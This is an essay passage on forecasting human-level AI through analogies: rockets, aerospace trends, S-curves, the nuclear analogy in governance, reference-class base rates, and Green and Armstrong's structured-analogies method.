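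Brooks uses rockets to argue that a goal modestly farther away than expected can be vastly harder to reach. For planets of the same density, the speed needed to reach orbit rises in proportion to the diameter. If the Earth were twice as wide, a launcher would need about 18.8 km/s instead of 9.4, and a hydrogen rocket's mass ratio would rise from 8.5 to 8.5², or about 72. If the Earth were four times as wide, the ratio would be about 5,000. Brooks says chemical rockets would probably fail on the planet twice as wide. That may be too pessimistic, since Apollo's rockets managed a total speed change of 18 km/s, though not against doubled gravity. His general point is still good, and it matters for human-level AI because nobody can calculate how far away that is.

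Brooks's argument that current AI can't reach human-level intelligence is weaker. Aeroplanes cannot reach the Moon because wings and jet engines need air. The altitude record for a jet aeroplane, set in 1977, is about 38 km, or a ten-thousandth of the distance to the Moon. The analogy meets Bartha's conditions only if neural networks depend on something that runs out before they reach human-level intelligence. Brooks does not name any such thing. Dreyfus at least said what he thought computers could not do, so people could later check whether he was right.

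AI's record since 2020 also counts against Brooks. That year, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly less than a third of the time. Within six years, language models had passed Turing's test and AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. These systems are still deep neural networks, but developers also trained them to work through problems step by step, gave them tools and ran them in large teams. Either these changes are the equivalent of better aeroplane engines, and aeroplanes have gone much further than Brooks led readers to expect, or they are the equivalent of rockets, which arrived within a few years.

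Brooks has not been proved wrong, because robots still cannot do much ordinary physical work and 94 of his 100 years remain. But he expected human-level intelligence to be out of reach "for a long, long time", and that is much harder to defend now than in 2020.

A commenter on the post pointed out a more basic difference, which is that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while there are many useful stages between current AI and a human mind. The commenter preferred a comparison with organic chemistry, where people thought living things contained a vital force until chemists learned to make their molecules one after another. This comparison fits AI's record better, but a useful stage need not lead to the next one. The commenter accepted that profitable stages might encourage people to continue with an approach that can't reach the goal.

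### Trends that stopped

Aerospace also shows the risk of extending a trend. In 1961 the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the top speed of vehicles since 1820 and found that, if the trend continued, people would travel faster than light by 1982. Instead, speeds almost stopped increasing. The United States gave up its supersonic airliner in 1971 and its nuclear rocket engine soon afterwards. The speed record for a jet aeroplane dates from 1976, and airliners are no faster now than in 1960.

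Aircraft and spacecraft speeds stopped rising far below the speed of light because flying faster takes much more fuel, people on the ground dislike sonic booms, and the money for the space race ran out. Two of these causes have counterparts in AI, where each further improvement from larger models takes far more computing power and investors may stop paying for it. But a more capable AI system can do kinds of work that earlier ones could not, while a faster airliner saves its passengers a few hours. AI can also help with AI research, whereas a fast aeroplane is no help in designing a faster one. Aerospace therefore shows that a steep trend can end long before it reaches a physical limit, but it is weak evidence that AI's will.

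An early trend can't show where it will end. Many technologies follow an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. In the standard version of the curve, the growth rate is

r × (1 − x/K),

where r is the initial rate, x is the present level and K is the ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 per cent slower than if there were no ceiling at all. At half the ceiling, it is half as fast. The data therefore say little about the ceiling until growth has slowed noticeably.

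Disagreements about AI often depend on which curve people think history follows. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics. The two political scientists argue that three questions separate the camps, none of which science can settle:

- Can a machine that is not biological be intelligent, and could people tell?
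- How far ahead can anyone usefully predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, keep a steady pace or stagnate?

The transformationalist view has been traced to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth in coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but holds that another with steeper growth always follows, so that progress as a whole is exponential. His critic Theodore Modis, a specialist in S-curves, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. One of Modis's own forecasts shows how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. Using data from the early 2000s, he expected internet use in the United States to settle at about 72 per cent, but it has since passed 90.

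Economists have measured part of what divides the camps. A 2020 study that Fisher and Severini cite estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, research effort would then have to double every 13 years, growing about 5.5 per cent a year. Whether progress speeds up or slows down may depend on how much of that effort AI can supply, which researchers can at least try to measure.

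Fisher and Severini argue persuasively that people bring a view of history to their forecasts and seldom defend it. But they go too far in saying that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must assume exponential progress. Steady progress will also be enough if little remains to be done. Their question about biology also matters less to a forecaster than they suggest, because a machine that can do the work will affect society whether or not philosophers agree that it is intelligent.

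### Lessons from a single case

Writers on AI policy often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They usually justify the comparison on the grounds that AI and nuclear technology both have peaceful and military uses and could cause harm on a global scale. Critics usually object that AI is software developed by companies, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of its danger.

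The works Hatz reviewed also acknowledge that nuclear weapons are a single case, and that nobody can rerun history with one feature changed. For example, one of the works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Another lists Cold War tension, secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty as reasons it failed. All of these were present at once, so the plan's failure can't show which of them would defeat a similar plan for AI.

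Hatz mainly concludes that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not very alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows mistakes to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to take seriously, since governments once discussed giving up the bomb. The last point is sound, because a single case is enough to show that something can happen, just as one Moon landing was enough to show that a premature idea can be feasible.

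A historical warning requires more similarity between cases than Hatz allows. One of the works argues that AI companies will not be able to keep their methods secret, because Soviet spies stole the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. This is a good warning only if AI companies are vulnerable to spying for similar reasons.

Some writers propose controlling the chips used to train AI as governments control uranium, and we can directly compare what makes each one controllable. Nobody can build an atomic bomb without uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can detect both. Advanced AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so the comparison partly holds. But chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive. Someone who steals a trained model can also copy it without the chips used to train it, which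 is not possible with a stolen bomb.

### Which cases count as similar

With several cases, a forecaster can calculate a base rate, which is often a better guide than a plan. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a school curriculum with a small team. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague with long experience how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The project took eight years.

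Kahneman's colleague knew which projects to compare, but a new technology belongs to many classes, and each may have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The table gives rough estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do virtually any human cognitive task by the end of 2036.

| Reference class | Record | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals that scientists eventually achieved | Half took 75 years or less, in Davidson's list | 9% |
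| Dated long-range forecasts by famous futurists | 7% correct for Kurzweil on Luu's count, 47% for Clarke on Arb's | 7% to 47% |
| Tasks on Dreyfus's list that computers still did badly at the end of 2016 | Four out of four done well by 2026 | 83% |

The first row assumes the same chance of success every year. If half of such goals are reached within 75 years, the chance in any ten years is 1 − 0.5^(10/75), or about 9 per cent. The third row uses Laplace's rule, with riddles, problems that need insight, translation in context and hard theorems as the four unfinished tasks. This gives (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 per cent.

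All three classes have faults. The first leaves out goals that nobody achieved, and its cases come mostly from before AI systems helped with research. In the second, the answer depends mainly on which futurist and which grader the forecaster picks. The third has the unusual advantage that a sceptic, Dreyfus, chose the tasks before anyone knew the results. But it contains only four cases, and a machine that can do any cognitive task must also do all those he did not list.

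The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For AI, the narrow classes have hardly any cases, and the broad ones contain projects that have little in common with it. Hesse's and Bartha's conditions help a little. They favour the third class, because the causes of success on those four tasks, larger neural networks and better training, are still operating. They don't support a figure as high as 83 per cent, since success on separate tasks may not lead to success on all of them together.

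### Testing a way to choose precedents

Forecasters rarely compare several classes or cases before they choose one. Green and Armstrong suspected that people usually find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, approved an oil refinery in Maine partly because it considered the Welsh port of Milford Haven similar. But Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs about AI and then found an analogy to match.

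The two researchers tested a more orderly method, and published the results as Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. They described eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. For each one, experts had to choose the actual outcome from a list of three to six. Some simply used their judgement. The others followed these steps:

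1. Describe as many similar conflicts as possible.
2. List how each one resembles the present conflict and how it differs.
3. Rate its similarity from 0 to 10.
4. Say which outcome on the list is closest to the way it ended.

The researchers then took the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast, whatever the expert personally expected.

| Method | Share of forecasts correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
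| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts who recalled only one case | 38% |
| Structured analogies, from experts who recalled two or more | 56% |
| The same, where the expert also had direct experience of the closest case | 60% |

Experts did worse when they predicted something other than what their own analogies implied. In the 22 cases where they did this, they were right 25 per cent of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Years of experience in conflict management did not improve the forecasts, and neither did discussing them with colleagues. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from the operations research society INFORMS, describes a companion study in which high-confidence forecasts were right less often than low-confidence ones (28 per cent against 41 per cent).

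The 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and accuracy with structured analogies ranged from 8 per cent for the takeover to 92 per cent for the dam. The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, and people who can recall several similar conflicts may simply know more about conflicts. It is also unclear whether recalling more cases helps because people combine them, since Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies and each did worse than using the most similar one alone.

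Someone forecasting AI could still borrow the method by listing several precedents and writing down what each implies before deciding which to trust. Powered flight suggests success within about 15 years of getting a good enough engine. Fusion suggests that the last steps can take decades after the physics is clear, and Concorde suggests that a machine can work and still lose money. The forecaster would then rate each precedent by its causes, such as whether partial success earns money, rather than by how dramatic the story is. Nobody has tested whether this improves forecasts about technology. Green and Armstrong could score their experts' forecasts because the conflicts were already over, but forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored until the outcome is known.
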